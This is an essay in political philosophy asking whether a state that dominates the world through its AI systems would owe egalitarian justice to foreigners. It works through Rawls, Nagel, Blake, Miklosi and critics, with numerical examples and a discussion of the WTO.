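# Whether a Global AI Hegemon Would Owe Justice to All Humanity

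## What the dispute is about

International distributive justice is the branch of political philosophy concerned with what people in different countries owe one another in income, wealth and opportunity. The modern debate began with the American philosopher John Rawls, whose book *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set a demanding standard of economic equality for a single society but no comparable standard for the world as a whole. Many readers thought he should have extended the standard beyond a single society, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) traces most of the later literature to that disagreement. Both sides wrote about a world of separate states that trade, negotiate and sometimes fight. Their theories are harder to apply to a world in which one state's artificial intelligence (AI) systems organize the lives of people everywhere.

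Suppose a foreign state governs the AI models used in a poor country. One model scores a farmer's application for a loan to buy seed, another determines which patients at the clinic see a doctor first, and a third determines where the local police patrol. The foreign state's officials write the models' rules and can change them or switch the models off. The farmer's own country still has a parliament and a flag. She has never visited the foreign state and has no vote there, and its citizens are on average five times as rich as she is. The dispute is about whether that state owes her help when her crop fails, and whether it owes her an equal share, as it might owe its own citizens.

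### Help and equality

To illustrate the difference between these two debts, suppose 10 units of income a year cover all of a person's basic needs. The farmer has 20 units, and a typical citizen of the foreign state has 100.

A humanitarian duty is a duty to relieve severe need. Anyone can claim it, wherever they live, and it ends once the need is met. The farmer can meet her basic needs twice over, so the duty requires nothing of the foreign state. If a bad harvest cuts her income to 6, the state must give her 4 units and no more. If both incomes double, to 40 and 200, the gap grows from 80 units to 160, but the duty still requires nothing.

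Egalitarian justice requires that inequalities in income, wealth and opportunity be justified to those who have less. The farmer's 20 units meet her needs, but she can still ask why the other person has 100. There may be a good reason, perhaps that closing the gap would leave both of them poorer, so egalitarian justice does not automatically require a transfer of 40 units to give each of them 60. It does require a justification that the farmer could accept, and the fact that she already has enough does not justify the gap.

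A humanitarian duty can be demanding. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything comparable ought to do so, whether the victim is a child drowning in a nearby pond or a stranger on another continent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015), which discusses his argument, puts the number of people living in poverty at about a billion. Helping them all could cost a rich state a great deal. But the cost would fall as need fell, and it would be zero in a world where everyone had at least the 10 units they needed. A duty of egalitarian justice would still apply in that world as long as some people had more than others.

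Nearly everyone in the debate accepts some humanitarian duty, including the philosophers who most firmly reject equality across borders. Some consider meeting basic needs a requirement of justice, while others reserve the word "justice" for what fellow citizens owe one another. This difference in wording matters less than whether the duty ends once basic needs are met.

### Rawls's two standards

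Rawls gave egalitarian justice its best-known modern form. He held that it properly applies to what he called the basic structure of a society, meaning the main institutions that shape people's life chances, such as the constitution, the legal system, the economy and the family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains why these institutions need justification more than any private club or church does. They determine who gets which rights, jobs and incomes, and they shape people's aims and characters. Most people cannot realistically leave their society, so staying does not amount to agreeing to its rules. The state also enforces those rules, often with serious penalties.

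Rawls proposed the difference principle for the economic part of the basic structure. Under this principle, economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. He ranked it third, after equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so a society may not give up either of those for higher incomes. The same encyclopedia entry illustrates the difference principle with four imaginary economies, giving the average lifetime income of a typical member of three groups in each.

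| Group | Economy A | Economy B | Economy C | Economy D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least advantaged | 10,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Most advantaged | 10,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |

Under Rawls's difference principle, economy C is the best choice, because the least advantaged get 30,000 there and less everywhere else. Economy A is perfectly equal, but it leaves everyone poorer. Choosing C over D requires a large sacrifice. The middle group is better off in D, and if the three groups are of equal size, D yields more than twice as much total income (620,000 against 270,000, counting one person from each group). The principle still favors C because the people at the bottom get 10,000 more there.

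If the principle applies to the farmer, and she is typical of the worst-off people in the world, the foreign citizen could keep 100 units only if no feasible set of rules would give people like her more than 20. If another feasible set would give them 30 and the citizen 80, justice would require it.

Rawls did not apply it that way. *A Theory of Justice* assumes, for simplicity, that a society is closed and self-sufficient, so that people enter it only by birth and leave it only by death. On that assumption the farmer's question never comes up. Critics found this restriction hard to reconcile with Rawls's argument that nobody deserves to be born into a rich family or a poor one, since nobody deserves to be born in a rich country either. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel ultimately defends the restriction, but in a passage that the Mises Review quotes, he calls being born in a poor country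 just as arbitrary as being born into a poor family.

Rawls gave his full reply almost three decades later in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which asks what principles should govern dealings between "peoples", meaning politically organised societies with their own governments. He imagines representatives of these peoples choosing the principles without knowing how large, rich or powerful their own people is. They choose eight, which include respecting one another's independence, keeping treaties, staying out of one another's affairs, honouring human rights, and assisting societies whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government. None of the eight resembles the difference principle, because Rawls thinks a people needs enough resources to sustain decent institutions and has no reason to insist on more.

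Like the humanitarian duty, the duty of assistance has a target and a cutoff point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts it. But its target is for every society to become "well-ordered", which roughly means that it respects human rights and gives its members a real part in political decisions. A society rich in oil can fall short of this, and it may then need advice and expertise more than money. The duty lapses once all societies are well-ordered, however unequal they remain. Unlike Rawls, his critics would regard great inequality between countries as an injustice even if everyone lived under decent institutions and nobody starved.

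Rawls had several reasons. One was respect for each people's choices. If one country saves more and another less, making the saver compensate the spender overrides decisions that both were entitled to make. Another was his belief that a people's wealth comes mainly from its political culture and institutions. He also held that there is no international basic structure, and that nothing stands above peoples except the principles they agree to follow.

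The appeal to national choices is the weakest of these, at least as an answer to individuals. Rawls accepts some undemocratic societies as members in good standing, so people can end up poor because of policies they had no say in. A farmer whose credit depends on rules written abroad has a similar complaint. The claim that there is no international basic structure described the world as Rawls saw it in the 1990s. It would be much harder to defend if one state's systems came to allocate loans, medical care and policing across the globe.

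Two other parts of *The Law of Peoples* bear on a dominant state even if the difference principle applies only within a society. Rawls objects to inequality between peoples when it damages relations between them, for example when one people is so rich that others can no longer negotiate treaties with it as equals. The remedy would be to shrink the gap enough to restore equal standing, which need not require nearly equal incomes. Rawls also wants each people to govern itself, and the farmer's country arguably no longer does, since its police are under foreign direction. If so, Rawls's theory would first require self-government for her people, and a share of the foreign state's wealth would not be a substitute.

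### Relational and non-relational views

Philosophers who disagree about the farmer may disagree about what makes equality a duty or about whether that condition holds between her and the foreign state. Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, quotes a definition by the political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni. Relational views hold that the demand for equality depends on facts about social interaction, so people owe equality only to those with whom they share some tie. Non-relational views hold that the demand applies to persons as such.

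A thought experiment from the literature imagines that the lost island of Atlantis rises from the sea, and that its people have had no dealings with anyone else. On a relational view, nobody owes the Atlanteans equality, though there would still be a humanitarian duty to help them if they were starving. On a non-relational view, they have the same claim to equality as anyone else. A person can therefore hold a relational view of equality and a non-relational view of aid, and many do. *Equal Standing in the Global Community*, a paper that defends global equality on relational grounds, gives duties to the global poor as its example of duties that need no prior interaction.

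Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, defends the political conception of justice, the view that duties of socioeconomic equality hold only among people subject to the same sovereign authority. He bases these duties on the coercion that a state exercises in its subjects' own name. Michael Blake and Sangiovanni also confine full equality to the state, Blake because of its coercive legal system and Sangiovanni because of the reciprocity among those who keep it going. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, in his early work, agree that duties of justice depend on ties between people, but they find those ties in world trade and its institutions. They therefore accept cosmopolitanism, the view that duties of justice hold, at least in part, among all human beings whatever their state. Simon Caney, Kok-Chor Tan and Pablo Gilabert are also cosmopolitans, but they do not base these duties on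 such ties. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel take a middle position, on which international bodies create some duties of justice that fall short of equality. According to *Against Relationalism in Global Justice Theory* (2014), Mathias Risse derives claims to basic needs from shared humanity and claims to equality from shared membership in a state.

Cosmopolitanism in this sense is a stronger view than the claim that everyone's interests count equally. Nagel can accept that the farmer matters as much as anyone else and still deny that a foreign state owes her equality.

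Non-relational cosmopolitans think the AI systems in the farmer's life make little difference to what she can claim. In their view, she had a claim to equality before the systems arrived, and the systems only change who can honour it. On relational views, the details of those systems could determine whether she has such a claim at all. This has the awkward consequence that the foreign state might be able to end a duty of equality by switching its systems off, even if that left the farmer worse off than before.

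### What an AI hegemon would be

An AI hegemon is a state whose lead in AI gives it lasting power over the terms on which everyone else lives. A state that is ahead for only a year or two would not qualify, since others could wait for its lead to pass. Neither would a regional power or a private company, although a state that controlled such a company might. No country holds this position in December 2026, so the farmer's case is hypothetical, and any verdict on it has to be worked out from theories about other kinds of rule.

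The hegemon's power could take three forms. AI might make one country's economy so large that all others must adapt to it, even though it gives no orders abroad. The country might run services abroad, as in the farmer's situation. Or it might use AI for surveillance and weapons to punish anyone in the world who disobeys it.

The form matters because each form has some but not all of the features of a sovereign, the body that makes and enforces the final rules for a population. In an ordinary modern state, the same body writes the law, punishes those who break it, shapes its subjects' life chances and tells them that they ought to obey. So theorists can disagree about which of these features grounds equality and still agree that fellow citizens owe it to one another.

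A hegemon might hold some of the kinds of power that a state normally combines, but not others. A country that only outgrew the rest could affect what the farmer earns and what she pays for fertiliser without making any rules for her. If it ran her bank, clinic and police, it would shape her prospects about as deeply as Rawls's basic structure does, and she might have no realistic way out. But her own parliament would still make the law on paper, and the hegemon's main threat would be to withdraw. A country that enforced its will everywhere would plainly coerce her, but it might never claim authority over her by telling her that she ought to obey and that it acts in her name. On Nagel's account, that claim is part of what makes power a relationship of justice. On this view, a hegemon could have more power over the farmer than her own government ever had and still owe her only relief from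 severe need.

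## The modern state and its citizens

The implications of Nagel's theory for the farmer depend on what Nagel thinks an ordinary state does to its own citizens. He starts from the claim by Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, that justice and injustice exist only where a sovereign can enforce rules. Nagel drops much of the rest of Hobbes's theory, including the defense of absolute monarchy and the idea that morality comes down to collective self-interest. He keeps the link between justice and sovereignty because he thinks it holds under a wide range of views about what justice requires.

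### Why justice needs a sovereign

Suppose a million people agree that everyone should have medical care, and each will gladly pay toward it every year if the others do too. They still have to decide how much doctors earn, which treatments are covered and which patients go first, and they have no assurance that everyone will pay. If a few thousand people keep their money, some of the willing ones will feel foolish and stop paying. According to Nagel, only a legal system can provide that assurance in a large population, because it has one authority to set the rules and a monopoly on force to back them up. Without one, a person who cares about justice can do little more than be ready to support just institutions if they become possible.

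This argument explains why there is no global justice at present, but it does not show that anyone should be content with its absence. A cosmopolitan could accept the whole argument and conclude that humanity should build a global sovereign if it safely can, because on the cosmopolitan view states are only tools for meeting a duty that each person has toward every other. Nagel says both sides think global justice would require global sovereignty, but they disagree about whether the absence of global justice is a moral failing.

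He therefore also has to claim that the state creates the relationship in which equality becomes a duty. He compares this with marriage and parenthood. A person who marries takes on duties to a spouse, but nobody has a duty to marry. Similarly, citizens of one state owe one another equality, but they have no duty to extend this duty to foreigners by forming a common state with them. Philosophers call such duties associative obligations.

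Not every duty is associative. Nagel thinks that the humanitarian duty and rights to bodily integrity, free expression and religious freedom bind everyone everywhere. He thinks people can make further demands only of their own state and fellow citizens: democratic government, equal citizenship, freedom from discrimination, equal opportunity, and public policies that correct an unfair distribution of wealth.

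Nagel thinks the political conception is probably correct, but he finds the choice between it and cosmopolitanism difficult and does not claim to have refuted cosmopolitanism. He also admits that the political conception is a very convenient view for people in rich countries.

### Citizens as subjects and supposed authors

Defenders of the political conception still have to answer the critics' point that people don't choose their country any more than they choose their parents. Nagel admits it is odd that the scope of the objection to arbitrary inequality should depend on membership in a society, which is itself arbitrary. Inequalities within a society shape people's whole lives, but so do inequalities between countries, so this effect cannot explain why the objection applies only within a society. He concludes that an inequality must deeply affect life prospects for the objection to apply,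 but that this is not enough.

He argues that the missing condition is a double role that every citizen plays. She is subject to the law and is also, in a phrase quoted in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), "one of those in whose name its authority is exercised." She may have voted against the law or never voted at all, but the state still treats her as one of its joint authors and holds her responsible for what it does. If it wrongs another country and has to pay compensation, she must contribute, even if she harmed nobody herself.

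The state also expects more from a citizen than obedience out of fear. It tells her that she ought to obey laws she disagrees with, and it relies on her to sustain them by paying taxes and respecting other people's property. Those laws advantage some people and disadvantage others. Nagel infers that she may ask why she should accept the resulting inequalities. If nobody can answer her, the state has no legitimate claim on her cooperation, and its demands are pure coercion.

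The result is a presumption against arbitrary inequality, though good reasons can overcome it. The presumption applies to the legal system as a whole, so a baker need not treat her rival's interests as equal to her own when she sets the price of bread. But the laws of tax, property and contract that let her keep the profit need a justification.

Nagel's argument thus requires both coercion and claimed authority. Without coercion, an association is voluntary, and Nagel thinks voluntary associations do not trigger egalitarian justice even if people have strong incentives to join and would lose a great deal by leaving. Claimed authority is a separate condition because force can be used without any claim to obedience. A robber and a tax collector may both take a third of someone's income under threat, but only the tax collector tells her that she owed the money and that it will be spent on her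 behalf. Nagel relies on this condition to deny that immigration controls create egalitarian duties toward the foreigners they keep out, and he thinks bodies that regulate trade also fail to meet the conditions for such duties.

On Nagel's theory, fellow members of a state owe justice to one another through their common institutions, and the state does not owe it to everyone within its reach. A wealthy citizen owes a poor one fair tax and property laws because each is both subject to those laws and a supposed author of them. The farmer would therefore have a claim to equality only if she and the foreign citizens belonged to one political society in the relevant sense. Showing that foreign officials affect her life, or even threaten her, would not be enough.

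### Blake's argument from autonomy

Michael Blake reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the idea that citizens author the law. In *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, Blake (2001) argues that a liberal theory can treat all human beings impartially and still require concern with relative shares only among people who live under the same coercive legal system.

His starting point is autonomy, roughly a person's ability to direct her own life. Coercion infringes it. When an official threatens a worker with prison unless he hands over part of his wages, the worker acts on the official's decision instead of his own, even if he has plenty of money left and many good options. Coercion therefore needs a justification, and the state coerces people constantly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion treats the enforcement of law as one of the clearest and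 most important cases.

Blake thinks the state may still coerce people if it can give each of them a reason that he or she could reasonably accept. Without law, people would be exposed to threats from anyone stronger than they are. In *Authority and Coercion*, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein similarly argues, in discussing Immanuel Kant, that the state is justified in using force and in claiming the authority to tell people what to do because arbitrary private force would otherwise prevail, even among people acting in good faith.

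What counts as an adequate reason depends on the law. A ban on assault protects rich and poor alike, and the state can justify it without mentioning anyone's income. Property and tax law are different because they determine who gets what. If the police remove a homeless man from an empty house, they do so because the rules assign the house to someone else. Some other possible rules would have left him with more. To justify using force against him, the state has to explain why it enforces these rules rather than others, which means explaining why his share is not larger.

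This step is crucial to Blake's argument, but a critic could say that the state need only show the homeless man that he would be worse off with no law at all. The best answer is probably that nearly every workable system of property meets that standard, so meeting it gives him a reason to accept some system, but not a reason to accept the one that leaves him with least.

Foreigners are outside this system of law. Blake thinks they have a claim if they are too poor to lead autonomous lives, but not simply because they have less. He counts some of the pressure governments put on one another as coercion, but it falls mainly on states, and no international authority imposes a comprehensive system of property and tax law directly on individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Blake with Nagel because both read Rawls's economic principles as part of what justifies a state's coercion,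 rather than as rules for cooperation in general. Nagel notes that he and Blake agree that absolute deprivation is an international concern and relative deprivation is not, but that Blake reaches this conclusion by asking what would justify infringing someone's autonomy.

### An inheritance law under both theories

Suppose a country has equal numbers of rich and poor families. As before, 10 units of income a year cover a person's basic needs. Parliament can leave inheritances untaxed, tax them at 40 percent or confiscate them, and it would spend any revenue on schools. The figures below give the average yearly income that children from each kind of family can expect as adults.

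| Law | Child of rich parents | Child of poor parents | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No inheritance tax | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 40 percent tax | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Full confiscation | 40 | 25 | 15 |

Rich parents save and invest less under confiscation, so it leaves the poor child with less than the 40 percent tax does. The humanitarian duty does not help Parliament choose among the three laws, since everyone has at least 20 units under each.

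If Parliament chooses no tax, the poor child's complaint, on Nagel's theory, begins with what the state will require of her as an adult. She will pay for the courts that enforce wills, and the state will tell her that she has a duty to respect the estates others inherit. It made the rule in her name as much as in the heir's. Yet the rule gives her 20 units when another would give her 30, and she loses out only because her parents had nothing to leave. She can ask why she should support the rule, and her parents' poverty doesn't give her a reason to.

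The inequality under the 40 percent tax is easier to justify. A gap of 50 units remains, but narrowing it to 15 by confiscation would leave her 5 units worse off. That justification would satisfy Rawls's difference principle, but it might not satisfy someone who cares more about equality itself. Nagel's argument does not settle this disagreement, because it is about when inequality needs a justification, and people who agree with him on that can disagree about which justifications are good enough.

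Blake would start from the state's use of force. If the poor child moves into a house that the heir owns and never uses, the state will send a bailiff to remove her. Because it uses force to uphold one distribution of property, the state owes her a reason for not upholding the one that would leave her with 30 units. It owes her this reason whether or not it regards her as an author of the law.

On either theory, the inheritance law gives no claim to someone in a neighboring country who also has 20 units, because no bailiff enforces it against her and nobody expects her to support it. If she moves across the border and takes a job, Blake's reason applies to her as soon as the new country's tax and property laws do. Nagel's probably does too, since he says equality extends to anyone who comes to belong to the society, although the description "author of the law" fits her less naturally before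 she can vote. Her income and the heir's might be the same as before she moved. Cosmopolitans find it hard to believe that crossing a border could make so much difference to what the two owe each other, while relational theorists think it should make a difference.

The theories would also imply different conclusions about a gang that seized a town and enforced its own inheritance rules without claiming that anyone had a duty to obey. This case resembles the tyrannies that critics raise as objections to Nagel.

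### Miklosi's reconstruction

Nagel says that citizens are responsible for what their laws do, and that arbitrary inequality therefore needs a justification, but he says little about how the second claim follows from the first. In course notes from Pomona College, the instructor reports that neither they nor one of the students could see the connection. The instructor also suspects Nagel of conflating two points: that people who uphold the rules have a duty to reduce the inequalities the rules create, and that people who must comply with the rules have a special complaint about those inequalities. In the inheritance case, the first point explains why the heir should support reform, and the second explains why the poor child can demand it.

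Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, tries to fill the gap with a theory of collective responsibility, which he acknowledges Nagel never supplied, and then criticizes the result. His reconstruction depends on what he calls the responsibility thesis, the claim that an inequality can be unjust only if some agent is morally responsible for it. The thesis has some intuitive appeal, because calling an inequality unjust implies that somebody ought to correct it, and it can seem unfair to put that burden on people who did not cause it.

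Large inequalities can arise from individually harmless acts. For example, thousands of parents leave a house to their children, some of those children marry other heirs, and after two generations a few families own ten houses each while others own none. No parent did anything wrong, and blaming each of them a little does not add up to responsibility for the whole pattern. Philosophers call this gap a responsibility shortfall. Only a collective agent, a group that can itself make choices and answer for them, could make up the shortfall.

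Miklosi borrows from the philosopher Philip Pettit to explain when a group is such an agent. For example, a parliament might have three parties of equal size, all of which agree that the country should introduce an inheritance tax if and only if the state needs more revenue and the tax would raise it.

| | Does the state need revenue? | Would the tax raise it? | Introduce the tax? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
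| Party 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Party 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each party's views are consistent, but a parliament that decided every question by majority vote would contradict itself. Two of the three parties think the state needs revenue, two think the tax would raise it, and two oppose the tax. To act consistently over time, the parliament needs procedures or officials that can settle on a coherent position, and some of its decisions will then differ from the majority view of its members. Pettit takes this as evidence that an organized group is an agent separate from its members. Such a group must also be able to carry out its decisions, which for a state means enforcing them.

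With these pieces in place, the whole argument has six steps:

1. An inequality can be unjust only if some agent is morally responsible for it.
2. When many people cause an inequality by acts that are each permissible, it can be unjust only if those people form a collective agent that is responsible for it.
3. Only groups with central decision-making and enforcement form such agents.
4. A collective agent owes people a justification for its effects on distribution only if they share responsibility for what it does.
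5. People share that responsibility only if the agent acts in their name, claiming authority over them.
6. So only people who live under common coercive institutions that act in their name can claim a justification for how those institutions distribute things.

Coercion enters the argument at step 3 and claimed authority at step 5. The reconstruction also explains why Nagel is reluctant to apply standards of justice to the world economy. If nobody is responsible for the overall pattern of global incomes, by step 1 that pattern cannot be unjust, however bad its humanitarian effects.

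### Miklosi's dilemma

Miklosi accepts step 3 and rejects step 1. He points out that an agent can be responsible for something without being blameworthy. Responsibility means that others can appraise the agent for it, whether with praise, blame or neither. A town council is responsible for the color of the park benches, but if every color is as good as any other, nobody can blame the council for choosing green.

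If the 80-unit gap between the rich child and the poor child is like the color of the benches and is not bad in itself, then the state's responsibility for the gap cannot make it unjust, and the poor child has no complaint even against her own government. If the gap is bad in itself, then a gap of the same size between children in two countries is bad as well. Perhaps no agent is responsible for that gap now, but the people who contribute to it have at least some reason to set up institutions that could reduce it. Nagel can avoid that conclusion only by giving up his objection to inequality within the state.

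Nagel cannot easily deny that people can have a duty to build institutions that do not yet exist. He follows Hobbes and Kant in thinking that people without a government have a duty to create or join one, because they cannot otherwise secure one another's basic rights. In *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, a master's thesis that Miklosi supervised, Mráz (2010) argues that the same reasons support creating a global authority, since separate states also face one another without a common sovereign. Nagel could reply that violations of basic rights are bad everywhere, whereas arbitrary inequalities are not. But he would still have to explain how the state makes an inequality unjust if it is not bad in itself.

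Nagel might appeal to the difference between doing and allowing. Many people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull him out, and it might likewise be worse for a state to create an inequality than for outsiders to leave one in place. Miklosi answers that this distinction matters only when the outcome is bad. If there is nothing bad about green benches, it doesn't matter whether the council painted them green or let them stay green. A revised version of Nagel's view could hold that arbitrary inequality is bad everywhere but unjust only within states. That position is coherent, but it would give cosmopolitans most of what they want, including some reason to create global institutions.

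Miklosi finds the same problem in the idea that laws made in our name give us a special complaint. This idea might mean that citizens have an interest in not being accomplices to their state's wrongs, or in not having to pay to put those wrongs right. Both concerns are reasonable, but they assume that the state has already done something wrong. He also doubts that sharing responsibility for an act should strengthen anyone's claim to redress. If a factory poisons a river and injures both its workers and the people living downstream, having helped run the factory does not put the workers first in line for compensation. If anything, the claim of the people downstream seems more urgent.

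Libertarians can avoid this problem by agreeing that nothing is unjust unless somebody is responsible for it, and adding that the 80-unit gap is not unjust at home either. Nagel cannot add this, because he wants to condemn the gap at home.

### Could membership make the difference?

Nagel could reply using material already in his paper. He could drop the idea that responsibility turns a neutral inequality into a bad one, and argue instead that membership in a political society changes what people may ask of one another.

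If a mother buys a bicycle for one of her two children and nothing for the other, the second child can reasonably ask why. If the boy next door gets a bicycle from his own parents, the second child has no similar complaint against them. The inequality is the same in both cases and may not be bad in itself. But unless the mother has a good reason, she wrongs the second child, because she owes her children equal treatment.

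Nagel says much the same about the state. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes, he objects to our being "fellow participants in a collective enterprise" whose coercively imposed institutions produce arbitrary inequalities. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes equality as a universal but conditional requirement to give equal status to anyone with whom we share a strong, coercively imposed political community. He also contrasts political communities with clubs. A person who dislikes a club's rules can stay out, but she cannot free herself from her society's laws except by emigrating. The terms of an institution that people cannot refuse to join must therefore meet a higher standard.

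This seems to get Nagel out of the dilemma. Miklosi assumes that inequality within the state is objectionable only if it is bad in itself, and the bicycle example suggests that this is false. Relationships can create a claim to equal treatment that did not exist before.

It does not fully establish Nagel's conclusion, however, partly because a higher standard need not be equality. A state could offer its members security, good schools and a decent minimum income, and claim that these are better terms than any voluntary club offers. Nagel needs a reason why members can compare their shares, and Blake's point about property law is the most promising one. The state must choose among distributions when it decides which property claims to enforce, so it has to be able to defend its choice to the people who end up with less.

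The other problem is that even if membership in a state is enough to create a duty of equality, other ties might be enough too. The mother's special duties to her own children do not settle whether she also owes something to other children in her care. Nagel does argue that economic cooperation alone is too weak a tie, but that separate claim needs its own defense. Mráz similarly argues that even if Nagel had shown how egalitarian duties arise, he would not have shown that they stop at the border.

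The family comparison also raises a problem for the condition of claimed authority. A father owes his children equal treatment whether or not he acknowledges them, and he cannot shed the duty by announcing that he rules the household by force alone. If political membership works like that, a person's actual position under a power she cannot escape matters more than what the ruler claims about it. Nagel would presumably answer that the state, unlike the father, creates the relationship by demanding obedience as a duty. He can give that answer, but the membership reply does not establish it.

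### Three tests for other kinds of power

Despite these problems, the two theories are definite enough to apply to powers other than the modern state. How they apply depends mostly on three questions.

**Does it coerce individuals?** A power coerces people if it gets them to comply by threat or force. The bailiff who evicts the poor child clearly does this, while a bank that rejects her loan application ordinarily does not, even if the refusal hurts her more. Blake also distinguishes a legal system that controls citizens directly from a threat to their government, which may or may not change the laws they live under.

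**Does it claim obedience as a duty?** A ruler passes this test by claiming that people have a duty to obey it, even if the claim is false and most of the population rejects it. A state that makes this claim usually has courts that find people guilty of wrongdoing and officials who defend the law as serving the people who live under it. A gang only has to announce what will happen to those who refuse. Elections are not necessary, and Nagel thinks even a colonial government can make the required claim. Blake's argument does not use this test.

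**Does it set the terms of property and work?** When a traveler changes planes in a foreign country, its police can arrest her during her three-hour stop, and its officials say that she has a duty to obey its laws. Hardly anyone would conclude that its citizens owe her an equal share of their wealth. Its laws do not determine how she earns a living, what she can own or what her children inherit. Both theories require this kind of influence over people's lives. Nagel's requires institutions that shape people's prospects from birth, and Blake's connects coercion to relative shares only through the laws that divide up property and income. Some critics, including Sangiovanni, think that coercion adds nothing once such conditions are in place.

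The modern state passes all three tests with respect to its own citizens, so Nagel and Blake rarely disagree about it. They would disagree about a power that used force on individuals and controlled how they worked and what they owned, but never told them they ought to obey. Blake's argument would require such a power to justify the relative shares of the people under it, and Nagel's would not.

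## The trading system and national borders

No government rules the whole world, but trade agreements already affect what almost everyone can sell abroad and at what price, and border controls determine where they may live and work. Critics of Nagel argue that these rules create duties of justice among people everywhere. One weakness in their argument is that trade officials do not seize property or imprison people, so it is doubtful that they coerce individuals at all. Another is that border guards, who plainly do use force on individuals, may not be claiming that foreigners have a duty to obey.

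### How trade rules bind

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers agreements on tariffs, subsidies and product standards among more than 160 members, nearly all of them states. Under its most-favored-nation rule, a government that lowers its tariff on rice from one member must normally lower it for all the others too. The rules bind only governments, and a farmer can neither bring a case at the WTO nor be fined by its officials.

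A government that thinks another has broken the rules can complain to a panel of trade experts. If the panel agrees and the offending government keeps its policy, the WTO can authorize the complainant to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs on the offender's exports. Walton (2009), in *Justice, Authority, and the World Order*, cites the European Community's rules on banana imports and its ban on hormone-treated beef, both of which led to heavy sanctions. In the beef dispute, the United States put 100 percent duties on products including Roquefort cheese, so some of the cost fell on French cheesemakers who had nothing to do with the ban.

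Walton cites a count showing that panels had looked into 181 disputes by July 2002 and that governments implemented 83 percent of the outcomes. Poor countries sometimes won against rich ones, as when Antigua and Barbuda beat the United States in a dispute over online gambling. But winning is worth less to such a small country, because American exporters would barely notice an Antiguan tariff.

The WTO is a poorer example of a body that enforces its own rules than it was in 2009. Its Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal from a panel, and it fell below that number in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, as it was still doing in 2025. A government that loses before a panel can now lodge an appeal that nobody is able to hear, and the ruling then never takes effect. Some members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to use arbitrators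 instead in disputes with one another, but the United States has not joined them.

### Bargains among governments

Nagel's answer would be the same even if the WTO's procedures worked perfectly. Governments control and fund such bodies, and their delegates bargain for their own countries' interests. The resulting rules are agreements among states, and each government enforces them on its own people in its own name. If a tariff raises the price of the farmer's fertilizer, her country's customs office collects it, and her own government tells her that she ought to pay. She can ask that government to justify the effect on her income. Nagel thinks she cannot ask the same of the foreign governments that negotiated the rules, much as a worker at one firm cannot demand that a supplier's owners explain why their staff earn more than she does.

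In *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* (Latin for "no justice outside the state?"), Cohen and Sabel (2006) object that even if people who share no state have no duty of equality to one another, it does not follow that they have no duties of justice. Strong statism holds that such people owe one another nothing beyond the humanitarian minimum. Weak statism holds only that duties of equality require a shared state, which leaves room for duties that demand more than the relief of need but less than equality. Nagel's conclusion requires strong statism, but his arguments about coercion and authorship support at most weak statism. Bodies such as the WTO and the International Labour Organization, which sets labor standards, make rules with large consequences for people who cannot realistically avoid them. Cohen and Sabel think those who make these rules must give weight to the interests of everyone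 affected and be ready to explain their decisions.

Suppose negotiators are discussing the subsidies that rich countries pay their growers, which push down world crop prices. With the subsidies in place, the farmer earns 20 units a year and a grower in a rich country earns 100. If governments cut the subsidies, she would earn 24 and the grower 97. She can meet her basic needs either way, so the humanitarian duty gives the negotiators no reason to prefer either policy. On Cohen and Sabel's view, they have to count her gain of 4 units in favor of the cut, and they owe her country an explanation if they decide against it. The fact that cheap grain keeps poor families elsewhere fed would be relevant to that explanation, but it would not be enough to say that the growers vote in the rich country's elections and she does not. Egalitarian justice also requires a justification for the 73-unit gap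 that would remain between the two after the cut.

This middle position suits the WTO, but it leaves open how much weight the farmer's interests should get. *A Brief for Pluralism*, a defense of coercion-based theories of global justice, is more definite. It argues that coercive rule is legitimate only if the people under it are able to object to it. To do that, they must be able to reason and to make and carry out some significant plans of their own, which requires food, shelter, education and health care. If nobody else provides these, the rulers must. The duty ends once people have those abilities, so it may require no more than a humanitarian duty would. But unlike a humanitarian duty, which falls on anyone who can help, this one falls on whoever does the coercing, and a ruler who neglects it loses the right to rule.

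### Could a country refuse to join?

Walton argues that the WTO already gives rise to full duties of justice, because it meets Nagel's condition once Nagel's idea of authority is made clear. If authority means power that citizens have authorized, then justice does not apply within undemocratic states. If it means claiming a right to rule, some international bodies qualify, since the United Nations makes such a claim about human rights. But a ruler could then avoid duties of justice by not claiming that right, which Walton finds unacceptable. He concludes that an institution has the relevant kind of authority when people have no acceptable alternative to its rules. He uses David Hume's example of a passenger who never chose to board a ship and does not consent to its rules merely by not jumping into the sea.

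WTO members have a legal right to withdraw. A country that did so would lose its most-favored-nation treatment, which would put its exporters at a disadvantage against competitors from countries that kept it. Walton expects that loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank would also be harder to get. When he was writing, no member had ever tried to leave. He cites North Korea and Turkmenistan as countries that suffer heavily from being outside the WTO, but they are weak evidence because both had many other reasons to be poor.

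Nagel could reply that this choice faces a country, not a person. Walton answers that the constraint reaches individuals too. The WTO binds the farmer's government, her government binds her, and she could not escape by moving, because almost every other country is also a member. Walton seems right that the WTO constrains her, but that does not necessarily mean it claims her obedience. If a bank will lend to a landlord only if he bans pets, his tenants are stuck with the bank's rule, but the bank has never told them that they have a duty to it. So Walton defeats Nagel only if being stuck with a rule matters more than being told that one ought to obey it.

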